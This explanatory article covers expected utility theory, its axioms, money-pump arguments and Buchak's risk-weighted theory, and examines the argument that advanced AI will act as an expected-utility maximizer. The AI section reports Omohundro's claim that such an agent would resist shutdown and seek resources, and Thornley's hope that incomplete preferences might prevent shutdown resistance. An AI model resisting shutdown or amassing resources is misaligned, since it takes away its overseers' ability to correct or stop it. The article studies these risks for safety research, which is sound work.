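# Non-expected-utility theories of rational choice and the coherence argument about AI

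## Expected utility, its axioms and the money pump

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it scores each possible outcome of an option by how good it is, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and chooses the option with the largest total. Daniel Bernoulli used the idea in 1738 to explain why a rich man and a pauper may reasonably value the same lottery ticket differently. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to cases where the probabilities are not given.

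Some philosophers and economists think expected utility theory is too narrow. Under the rival theories they defend, a rational agent may give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes, or may decline to assign a precise probability to an event it knows little about. The dispute also matters to AI safety researchers. Many of them have made the coherence argument, which holds that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, that only expected-utility maximizers avoid it, and that advanced AI will therefore act as an expected-utility maximizer. If an agent can follow one of the rival theories and still avoid exploitation, the argument's second premise is false. Even then, what rationality requires, what advanced AI will do, and what its designers should aim for are separate questions.

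### Lotteries and utilities

A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A raffle ticket with a 5% chance of $500, a 15% chance of $50 and an 80% chance of nothing is a lottery, and $100 for certain counts as one too. Agents have preferences between lotteries. In the usual notation X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y that it is indifferent between them, and X ≿ Y that it likes X at least as much as Y. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility (EU) of a lottery L that yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ is then

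EU(L) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry with the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry without the umbrella has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Expected utility theory therefore requires the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, which a ranking alone does not provide.

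Lotteries can be used to measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and we raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The endpoints of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so multiplying every utility by a positive constant or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change how the theory ranks options.

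### The four axioms

This way of measuring utility assumes that the traveller values lotteries at their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern removed that assumption by stating conditions on preferences alone and showing that any agent who meets them ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The usual modern statement has four conditions. Below, pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, where X and Z may themselves be lotteries.

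Completeness requires that for all options X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, meaning that the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone violates it if they have no preference between an apple and an orange, and still have none after the seller adds a penny to the apple. If they were indifferent, the penny would make them prefer the apple. A lack of preference that survives such a small improvement is a preferential gap. Whether Completeness is a substantial demand depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, the axiom looks trivial, since an agent faced with two options must end up with one of them. But if a preference is a judgment that one option is better, an agent may not have made that judgment.

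Transitivity requires that if X ≿ Y (the agent likes X at least as much as Y) and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who violates this rule. He cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in those comparisons he prefers less sugar for his health. He can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there he prefers three because he likes sweet coffee. He therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

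The continuity axiom requires that if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. No outcome is so good or so bad that its probability ceases to matter. Someone who violates continuity might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, yet refuse any gamble that risks death for the second bar, however small the risk. Many people feel this way when asked about risks to their lives, but the same people will accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill.

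Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries survive mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. Formally, if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. The rationale is that if the third lottery comes up, the choice made no difference, and if it does not, the agent has what it would have had in the original choice. Someone violates independence if they prefer $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into both options. Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms, partly because preferences of this kind are common.

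### What a representation theorem proves

In their representation theorem, Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. It is easy to show that preferences ranked by expected utility satisfy the axioms. Completeness and Transitivity hold because expected utilities are real numbers, and Continuity and Independence follow from the expected utility formula by simple algebra.

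The other direction follows the traveller's route. Take the best and the worst outcome, Cardiff and Amsterdam. By Continuity (with help from the other axioms) every outcome in between matches some lottery over these two, and the chance of Cardiff in that lottery serves as the outcome's utility. By Independence, the agent can replace an outcome inside a larger lottery by its match and be no better or worse off. Suppose that a lottery gives Bangkok or Cardiff with equal chances. Replace Bangkok by its 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and the whole becomes a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam with a chance of 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 7/8 of Cardiff. That figure is also the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and an agent that obeys Independence prefers the larger chance. (The derivation also assumes that the agent treats a lottery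 over lotteries as equivalent to the single lottery it amounts to.)

The theorem shows only that such an agent chooses *as if* it were maximizing expected utility. The agent need not store utilities, calculate, or want anything that corresponds to u. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, according to several philosophers, an agent that can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer can also be represented, with different numbers, as one that fails to maximize expected utility and whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. The encyclopedia's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), sets out the two main responses. Realists take utility to measure something real, such as strength of desire. Formalists, among them many economists, take it to be only a convenient summary of preferences. The theorem is compatible with both views.

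### Savage and the sure-thing principle

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the probabilities in a lottery are given, as they are in a casino. A mountaineer wondering whether the weather will hold has no such figures. Savage therefore had agents choose between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and derived both probabilities and utilities from the agents' preferences.

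An agent's probabilities can be derived from her preferences between bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than if a fair coin lands heads evidently thinks rain more likely than heads. Comparisons with a draw from a hundred numbered tickets give a closer estimate. If she would rather bet on rain than on tickets 1 to 59, but would rather bet on tickets 1 to 61 than on rain, her probability for rain is between 0.59 and 0.61. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, together with a utility function whose zero and unit are again arbitrary, and the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. She therefore chooses as if she had these probabilities as well as these utilities.

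Savage's counterpart of Independence is the sure-thing principle, under which the choice between two options should not depend on states in which both give the same result.

| Option | If it stays dry | If it rains |
|---|---|---|
| Concert, small refund | open-air concert | $10 |
| Boat trip, small refund | boat trip | $10 |
| Concert, large refund | open-air concert | $80 |
| Boat trip, large refund | boat trip | $80 |

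By this principle, someone who prefers the concert to the boat trip when both tickets carry the small refund must also prefer the concert when both carry the large one, because a refund that is the same for both tickets gives no reason to favor either. The principle is attractive in cases like this, but people who avoid bets with unknown odds often violate it.

Savage's stronger result requires stronger assumptions about what the agent can compare. His agents must rank acts that yield the same outcome in every state. Critics have objected that these include an act that brings bliss to everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out humanity.

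### Risk aversion inside the theory

An expected-utility maximizer can be cautious. Suppose an agent takes $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble pays $50 on average, so the agent gives up $10 of expected money to avoid the risk. Bernoulli explained this by proposing that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, which makes the graph of utility against money concave.

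The square root is a convenient function with this shape. For an agent with no other money, $40 has utility √40 ≈ 6.32, while the gamble has expected utility 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. The agent takes the $40, and would take any sure sum above $25, since √25 = 5. Utility properly applies to the agent's total wealth, so the choice can change with the starting amount. If the same agent starts with $1,000, the sure $40 gives utility √1,040 ≈ 32.25 and the gamble gives expected utility 0.5 × √1,100 + 0.5 × √1,000 ≈ 32.39, so the agent gambles. Similarly, in Bernoulli's own example, a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but a pauper may not.

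All the caution in these examples comes from the shape of the utility curve. The formula multiplies each utility by its probability and adds the results, so an agent that maximizes expected utility has no aversion to risk in utility itself. For example, it is indifferent between a sure utility of 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0. Most of the later dispute about risk is about whether a rational agent may also be cautious in a way that no utility curve can express.

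### The money pump

One argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose money for nothing. In Gustafsson's example, set in a dean's office in 1955, a job candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. When salaries differ only slightly, the candidate goes by prestige, and so prefers A to B and B to C. But the salary gap between A and C is large enough to outweigh prestige, so the candidate prefers C to A. The candidate would pay $20 to swap any of these contracts for one they prefer.

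The dean offers to exchange A for C at a price of $20, and the candidate accepts. The candidate then pays another $20 to exchange C for B and a third $20 to exchange B for A. The candidate is back to the original contract but $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

Here, a plan specifies what the agent will choose at every point it may reach. Accepting all three offers and refusing all three are both plans that end with contract A, but accepting them costs the agent $60. Accepting them is therefore a *dominated plan*, meaning that another plan the agent could have followed has a result that is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A *money pump* is a sequence of offers, known in advance, in which an agent's own preferences lead it to follow a dominated plan, usually to someone else's gain. The agent's loss can be anything it would rather keep, not only money.

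The words "known in advance" are essential because a money pump is evidence against an agent's preferences only if the agent knows from the start every offer it will get. A trader who loses to someone with better information may only have lacked that information, which is not a defect in the trader's preferences.

The candidate can use that same knowledge to escape the dean's simple scheme. Suppose that a refusal ends the negotiation and that the candidate reasons backward from the last offer. A candidate who held B would pay for A. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A at a total cost of $60, whereas refusing it means keeping C at a cost of $20, which the candidate prefers. So the candidate accepts the first offer, refuses the second and leaves with C. The candidate has paid $20 for a contract they prefer to A, and the plan is not dominated.

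In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) rearranged the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The candidate again starts with A. The dean first offers to end the meeting for $20, with the candidate keeping A. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to exchange A for B for free, and if the candidate refuses again, to exchange A for C. Accepting any offer ends the meeting. At the last stage the candidate would take C, so the second stage is really a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. The first stage is therefore a choice between B and A less $20. The candidate prefers A to B by more than $20 and so pays, even though refusing all three offers would have meant keeping A for free.

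An earlier money pump for agents with foresight, in which the dean would repeat the offers that the candidate refused, assumed that the candidate would still trust themselves to choose rationally later, even after an irrational choice. The new design doesn't need this assumption, because the recommended choice ends the sequence at once. It still assumes that at each stage the candidate considers only the contracts that are still available. A candidate who resolved at the start to refuse every offer, and did so, would lose nothing, but Gustafsson spends a chapter arguing that this strategy is not rational.

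He thinks that preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, however rare the bad one is. He does not claim that anybody is likely to meet such a dean. His claim about rationality is not enough to predict how an agent will behave, because an agent with cyclic preferences that never meets the wrong sequence of offers loses nothing by them and so has no losses to learn from.

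## The claim that an AI nobody can exploit must maximize expected utility

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue about what rationality requires. Since 2007, writers on AI have used the same kind of reasoning to predict how advanced machines will behave.

### How the argument developed

Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on AI that could improve itself, gave the first version of this argument. Economists had derived expected utility from axioms that a rational agent should accept, but an AI that arose in some complicated way might not obey them. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, thought it more convincing to show that an agent loses out by breaking the axioms. He therefore recast them in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by its own standards. For example, an agent that prefers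 San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and fuel driving in circles. He claimed that an agent with no vulnerabilities "must behave as a rational economic agent", by which he meant an expected-utility maximizer.

Omohundro expected AI systems to remove their own vulnerabilities. He contrasted them with a bird that spent a month attacking its reflection in the bumper of his family's car. Evolution would correct this behavior only if the species lived among many shiny bumpers, whereas a self-improving AI could look for flaws in its own preferences before anyone exploited them. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he limited his prediction to vulnerabilities that would not take too many resources to repair. He also concluded that a chess robot that maximizes its expected number of wins would resist being switched off,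 because it cannot win games while it is off, and would try to acquire resources that might help it win more. This conclusion made the argument important to safety researchers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the argument its best-known form in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the website Arbital. In one example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she lost 3 apples for nothing. No single exchange rate could justify her trades, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3. If she had kept to one rate, we could describe her as assigning a utility to each fruit.

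Another of his examples adapts an experiment that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, which violates Independence.

Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects either the sure $1 million or the 90% chance of $5 million, and is initially set to the sure million. Someone will toss a coin, and the player gets the selected prize only if it lands tails. Before the toss, the player therefore faces a choice between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the player pays another penny to move it back. The player has then spent two cents, and the switch is back where it started. As it stands, this is not a money pump in the strict sense, because the player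 does not know about the second offer in advance. A player who did know would expect to move the switch back after tails, and so would not pay the first penny.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that such demonstrations are not theorems, but he took them to illustrate a large family of real theorems, which he called "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". He thought that the real argument for expected utility was the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald. He also allowed that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. He concluded that an advanced AI would by default look to humans at least approximately like an expected-utility maximizer, provided that they could not see it making circular choices.

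*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Katja Grace for the research group AI Impacts, accepted that an agent that violates the axioms can lose things it values, but denied that advanced AI must therefore obey the axioms. An agent will change on its own only if it can detect the violation, faces a large enough risk of loss, sees the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its preferences. AI Impacts concluded that there is a "coherence pressure" on AI systems, but that it may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

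### Three premises

These writers make claims of different strengths and leave some assumptions unstated. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, divided the argument into three explicit premises. He considered AI systems with roughly human cognitive abilities or better.

The first premise, which he called EXPLOITABILITY, is that for each of the four axioms, there is an argument showing that an agent violating it would accept a series of trades leading to a guaranteed loss. AVOIDANCE is the premise that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way. If both are true, advanced AI will satisfy all four axioms, and by the representation theorem it will behave as if it maximized expected utility. INFORMATIVENESS adds that knowing this would help us predict what the AI will do. The conclusion follows without INFORMATIVENESS,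 but it would then be of little use.

Bales rejects all three premises as stated, while defending weaker versions of the argument. He argues that AVOIDANCE fails because full immunity to exploitation may do an AI more harm than good, and that INFORMATIVENESS fails because an observer can describe any behavior as maximizing some utility function. Those two premises concern how developers build AI systems and what the systems care about. The theorems were supposed to establish the remaining premise, EXPLOITABILITY.

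### What the cited theorems prove

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose work Bales cites, examined the results that writers on AI had called coherence theorems. He found none showing that an agent is liable to follow a dominated plan unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences between lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if some expected-utility function represents them | It has no bearing on dominated plans |
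| Savage | Preferences that satisfy his axioms fit a probability function and a utility function | It has no bearing on dominated plans |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences between propositions have a similar representation | It has no bearing on dominated plans |
| Dutch book arguments | Bets can guarantee a loss to an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability | They constrain beliefs and leave preferences free |
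| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor dominated plans |
| Complete class | If no other decision rule dominates an agent's rule, the rule maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The first three are representation theorems. They connect the axioms to expected utility but give no reason to obey the axioms, which requires a separate argument. Money pumps are such arguments, but they have premises of their own. For instance, Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume Completeness, so they do not apply to an AI whose preferences have gaps.

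A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent regards as fair but that together guarantee it a loss. Arbital's example is someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Suppose this person is offered 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they will give up a whole apple for a guaranteed 0.8 apples.

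*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) limits how much a predictive model can be made to lose when its present forecast differs from the average of the forecasts it expects to make after learning more. If D is the largest difference between the probabilities that these two forecasts give to any event, a bettor with limited liability can extract at most D/(1 + D) of the model's initial wealth as a sure loss, which is 20% when D is 0.25. But a model with perfectly coherent forecasts could still choose between gambles by a rule other than expected utility, and this result would not apply to it.

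Omohundro gave his own derivation in the appendix to *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). Thornley mainly objects that Omohundro never argues for Completeness. The risk of driving in circles is a reason to avoid circular preferences, but an agent can avoid them without having a complete ranking. For example, someone with a preferential gap between an apple and an orange has no cycle for anyone to exploit. Thornley also objects that Omohundro ignores Continuity.

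### The complete class theorem

Wald's theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument needs, because its starting point is dominance. Suppose that the world is in one of several possible states and that an agent makes an observation before it acts. A decision rule δ selects an action for each observation x the agent might make. A loss function L assigns a number to each action in each state θ, with lower numbers for better results. The rule's *risk* in a state is its average loss there, over the observations the agent might make:

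R(θ, δ) = E[L(θ, δ(x)) | θ].

One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and is lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. A *Bayes rule* minimizes Σ π(θ) R(θ, δ) for some assignment π of probabilities to the states. This is equivalent to maximizing expected utility if we treat losses as negative utilities.

According to Wikipedia's *Complete class theorem*, when the number of states is finite and a technical condition holds, the Bayes rules form a complete class, meaning that for any other rule, some Bayes rule dominates it. Every admissible rule is therefore a Bayes rule. With infinitely many states, some admissible rules may match only the limit of a sequence of probability assignments.

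An admissible rule need not correspond to probabilities that are above zero for every state, although writers sometimes state a stronger version of the theorem in which it must. Suppose a forecaster must report a probability p that a coin will land heads, and loses (1 − p)² if it does and p² if it lands tails. Always reporting 0 is admissible, because any other report does worse if the coin lands tails. But it minimizes expected loss only for someone certain of tails.

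Wald's theorem rests on substantial assumptions. The loss function assigns a number to every result, so any two results are comparable and the preferences are transitive. An agent with preferential gaps has no such function. The definition of risk averages losses within each state, which assumes that the agent evaluates gambles with known chances by their expected utility. Theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes of such gambles reject this assumption, and the theorem provides no argument against them.

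The theorem also applies to a decision problem taken as a whole. An agent that judges options by their worst result prefers a sure 40 units of utility to a bet that yields 100 if it rains and nothing otherwise. It also prefers the sure 40 to a bet that yields 100 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. Each choice is admissible on its own, since the first fits a probability of rain of at most 40% and the second a probability of at least 60%. But if both choices are parts of one problem, choosing the sure option twice yields 80 units, while taking both bets yields 100 whatever the weather. An agent that considered the two offers together would take both bets, even if it cared only about the worst case. The theorem therefore constrains an agent's overall plan, but the probabilities that fit the plan may change with the set of offers.

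Thornley's critics suggested that the complete class theorem was the result he was looking for. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, gives a counterexample to a general version of that idea, using a game with infinitely many states. The player can refuse to play and get 0, or choose a whole number. The player gets −1 if that number matches a hidden number, and 1 otherwise. Refusing is undominated, since any number the player chooses might be the hidden one. But refusing doesn't maximize expected utility under any probabilities and utilities that respect the order of the outcomes. Whatever the player's probabilities are, some numbers are so unlikely to be the hidden one that choosing one of them has higher expected utility than refusing.

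A commenter on the post objected that a player who turns down every good bet because it might lose is still doing something wrong. The example also depends on how we compare strategies. Suppose the player may choose a number from 1 to 100 at random, and a match has utility −1 while any other choice has utility 1. Whatever the hidden number is, the chance of a match is at most 1%, so the average utility is at least 0.98. This random choice dominates refusing by Wald's standard, which averages within each state, but not by the post's standard, which compares the outcomes themselves.

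### A dispute about a word

Many readers rejected Thornley's conclusion that there are no coherence theorems. They replied that the theorems are real and bear on how coherent agents behave, and that he had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing qualified. They also argued that a plain-English summary of a theorem cannot be expected to list every assumption.

One critic proved a small theorem about an agent that, for any two possible worlds, has an amount it would pay to swap the first for the second. If no series of swaps can return the agent to its starting world with less money, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that ruling out cycles is much less than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The setup also assumes Completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every swap.

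His general answer was that the label "coherence theorem" does not matter. Coherence theorems exist if the term is defined broadly, but they don't support the claim that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated plans, and no theorem meets a definition narrow enough to support that claim. He and the critic who had offered the small theorem came to agree on the mathematics, but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had only left out a condition they thought harmless.

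The condition matters because an agent may be able to violate Completeness without ending up worse off. Thornley argued that an agent with preferential gaps can avoid dominated plans by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Some critics answered that an agent following this rule will look to an observer as though its preferences were complete. Bales, who is interested in modelling behavior, also suspects that an exploitation argument for Completeness succeeds. This disagreement is about what an AI would do, so changing the terminology would not settle it.

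### The missing argument for Continuity

Bales bases his own objection to EXPLOITABILITY on Continuity. No one has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates Continuity.

The closest thing to such an argument applies to an agent that would refuse any risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar. Let A be two candy bars, B one candy bar and C sudden death. The argument assumes that a slightly worse version of A, such as two candy bars minus a penny, is still better than B. By Transitivity, it is also better than any gamble between A and C. The agent will therefore pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of death, or a risk of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01%, and so on without end.

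Paying a fixed price for an arbitrarily small benefit is not a guaranteed loss, though it may seem foolish, because the agent might have died if it hadn't paid the penny. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and considers three ways to repair the coherence argument.

One response is that advanced AI will avoid quasi-exploitation too, but Bales doubts this. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and would then accept some finite loss to avoid any chance of it. This needn't make the AI easy to swindle. If a stranger promised it infinite value in return for £100, it could reasonably conclude that the stranger was probably lying and that it could pursue infinite value better by using the money in other ways.

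Another repair is to give up Continuity. Mathematicians have had models of agents that don't require Continuity since the 1950s, and later models drop Completeness as well. But a model with so few constraints may be of little use for predicting what an AI will do. Bales also takes seriously the option of keeping Continuity as a simplifying assumption and using exploitation arguments to defend only the other three axioms. Researchers using the model would then have to remember that Continuity was assumed for convenience.

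The gap in the argument offers little support to the rival theories. An agent that violates only Continuity can still rank gambles much as an expected-utility maximizer would, for example by first minimizing the chance of death and then maximizing expected candy. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes violates Independence, and one that declines to rank some options violates Completeness. Bales thinks exploitation arguments can be given for both axioms, so defenders of these agents need a different reply.

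### Three readings of the claim

The claim that an unexploitable agent must maximize expected utility can be a requirement of rationality, a prediction about AI or a target for designers. Yudkowsky combines the first two at the end of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he proposes expected utility both as a framework for checking one's own decisions and as a default description of what advanced AI will look like.

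Philosophers mostly debate whether rationality requires maximizing expected utility. Most of the rival theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are about how people ought to choose, although many other theories only describe behavior and were developed because real people don't maximize expected utility. To refute the requirement, a philosopher only has to show that one rival theory is rationally permissible. They can show that agents who follow the theory avoid dominated plans, or argue that losing in some contrived sequence of offers doesn't make an agent irrational.

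Predicting an AI's preferences requires different premises from showing which preferences are rational. For example, Gustafsson assumes *Separability*, the principle that an agent partway through a sequence of choices should choose as if the sequence began there, whatever options it passed up earlier. This principle of rationality can be true even if nobody follows it. To predict that AI systems will have complete preferences, though, one would have to assume that they will in fact ignore the options they turned down. An AI that took those options into account would falsify that assumption, even if Gustafsson were right that doing so is irrational.

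Proving that a preference is rationally permissible therefore does not refute the prediction. Even if it is rational to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, developers might still select AI systems by their average score over thousands of tasks, and so end up with expected-utility maximizers. To challenge the prediction, defenders of a rival theory would have to show that an AI could follow the theory without losses large enough for training, competition or the AI itself to correct. They would also need some reason to think that developers will produce such a system and that it will keep following the theory. Likewise, a proof that only expected-utility maximizers are rational would not guarantee that advanced AI will maximize expected utility.

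Designers have a choice about whether to build AI systems that maximize expected utility, since neither the requirements of rationality nor predictions about AI settle the question. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using representation theorems to evaluate AI models and to regularize them, which means penalizing departures from a standard during training. It tests, for example, whether a model's probabilities are open to a Dutch book and whether its investment choices fit expected utility. Thornley thinks the coherence argument fails, and he would rather use the freedom this gives designers. He hopes that incomplete preferences could help keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. To justify a rival theory as a design target, its advocates would have to show that a system built on it is safer or more useful than an expected-utility maximizer, that the gain outweighs any loss in performance,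 and that the system would not rewrite itself into a maximizer.

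## Risk-weighted expected utility

Many people give extra weight to the worst outcomes of a gamble, and so violate Independence. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks this can be rational, and her theory of risk-weighted expected utility (REU) describes how such people choose. Allais, whose experiment Yudkowsky adapted, published the standard example of their preferences in 1953 as an objection to expected utility theory.

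### The Allais paradox

Allais described two choices. The first is between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise. Most people take the chance of $5 million, since the prize is much larger and the odds are almost the same. The second is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Here most people take the sure million.

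No utility function yields both preferences. Suppose that u did. The preference for the 10% chance of $5 million would mean that

0.10 u($5M) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1M) + 0.89 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1M).

The preference for the sure million would mean that

u($1M) > 0.89 u($1M) + 0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($1M) from both sides leaves

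0.11 u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0).

This contradicts the earlier result. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the curve, so no amount of ordinary risk aversion helps.

The conflict with the sure-thing principle is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles all four gambles.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $5M | $0 | $5M | $0 |
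| 11% chance of $1M | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Mixed lottery | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Sure million | $1M | $1M | $1M |

In each choice, the two options give the same result on tickets 12 to 100, so by the sure-thing principle those tickets should not matter. Without them, the two choices are identical.

Allais meant the paradox as an argument about "the rational man", according to Mongin (2019) in *The Allais paradox*, but later researchers mostly treated it as evidence about how people behave. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, report two reasons he gave for the preferences. One is that it is prudent to keep a large prize when it is guaranteed. The other is that a 1% chance of nothing can reasonably count for more when it stands alone. Ticket 1 is the only losing ticket in the mixed lottery, but it is one of 90 in the 10% gamble.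 Independence rules out giving that 1% chance more weight in the mixed lottery.

### What a utility curve leaves out

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak compares two people who both prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only with a concave utility curve. That is a fair description of Alice, but it is false of Bob if utility measures how much someone values money.

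A formalist, who takes utility to be only a summary of preferences, can reply that the curve doesn't misrepresent anything about Bob. But a curve fitted to some of his choices also has implications for his other choices, and in 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that these implications can be absurd. Suppose that an agent, however rich or poor, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If it maximizes expected utility and its curve is concave, it must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Under the same assumptions, an agent that would always refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,050 must also refuse an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining any sum.

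The result follows because the utility curve has to flatten quickly. If an agent with wealth w refuses the $110 bet, the next $110 would add less utility than the last $100 did. On a concave curve, a dollar at w + $110 is then worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at w − $100. So the value of an extra dollar falls by at least one-eleventh with every $210 of added wealth, and after $21,000 it is less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. The total utility of all possible gains is therefore limited, and a modest loss can outweigh it.

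The agent need not be cautious at every level of wealth. Suppose it refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 only while its lifetime wealth is below $350,000. With $340,000, it must still refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Most people who refuse the first bet would accept the second.

### The formula

Buchak's rule starts from a different way of writing expected utility. A gamble with two outcomes guarantees at least the worse one, and offers some probability p of improving on it. Its expected utility is therefore

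u(worse) + p × [u(better) − u(worse)].

Buchak replaces p with r(p), where the *risk function* r represents how much the agent cares about an improvement it will get with probability p. If an agent values money linearly and has r(p) = p², an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = $25 to it.

With more than two outcomes, the agent first lists them from worst to best, as x₁ to xₙ. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since it is certain to get at least that much. For each step up the list it then takes the increase in utility, multiplies it by r of the probability of getting at least the higher outcome, and adds the product to the total:

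REU = u(x₁) + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ r(pᵢ + … + pₙ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)].

In Buchak's example, a gamble gives $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. The agent is sure of $1, has a 1/2 chance of at least $1 more, and has a 1/4 chance of a further $2. With linear utility and r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.0625 × 2 = $1.375. Its expected value is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = $2.

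The function r must run from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decrease. Otherwise its shape is up to the agent.

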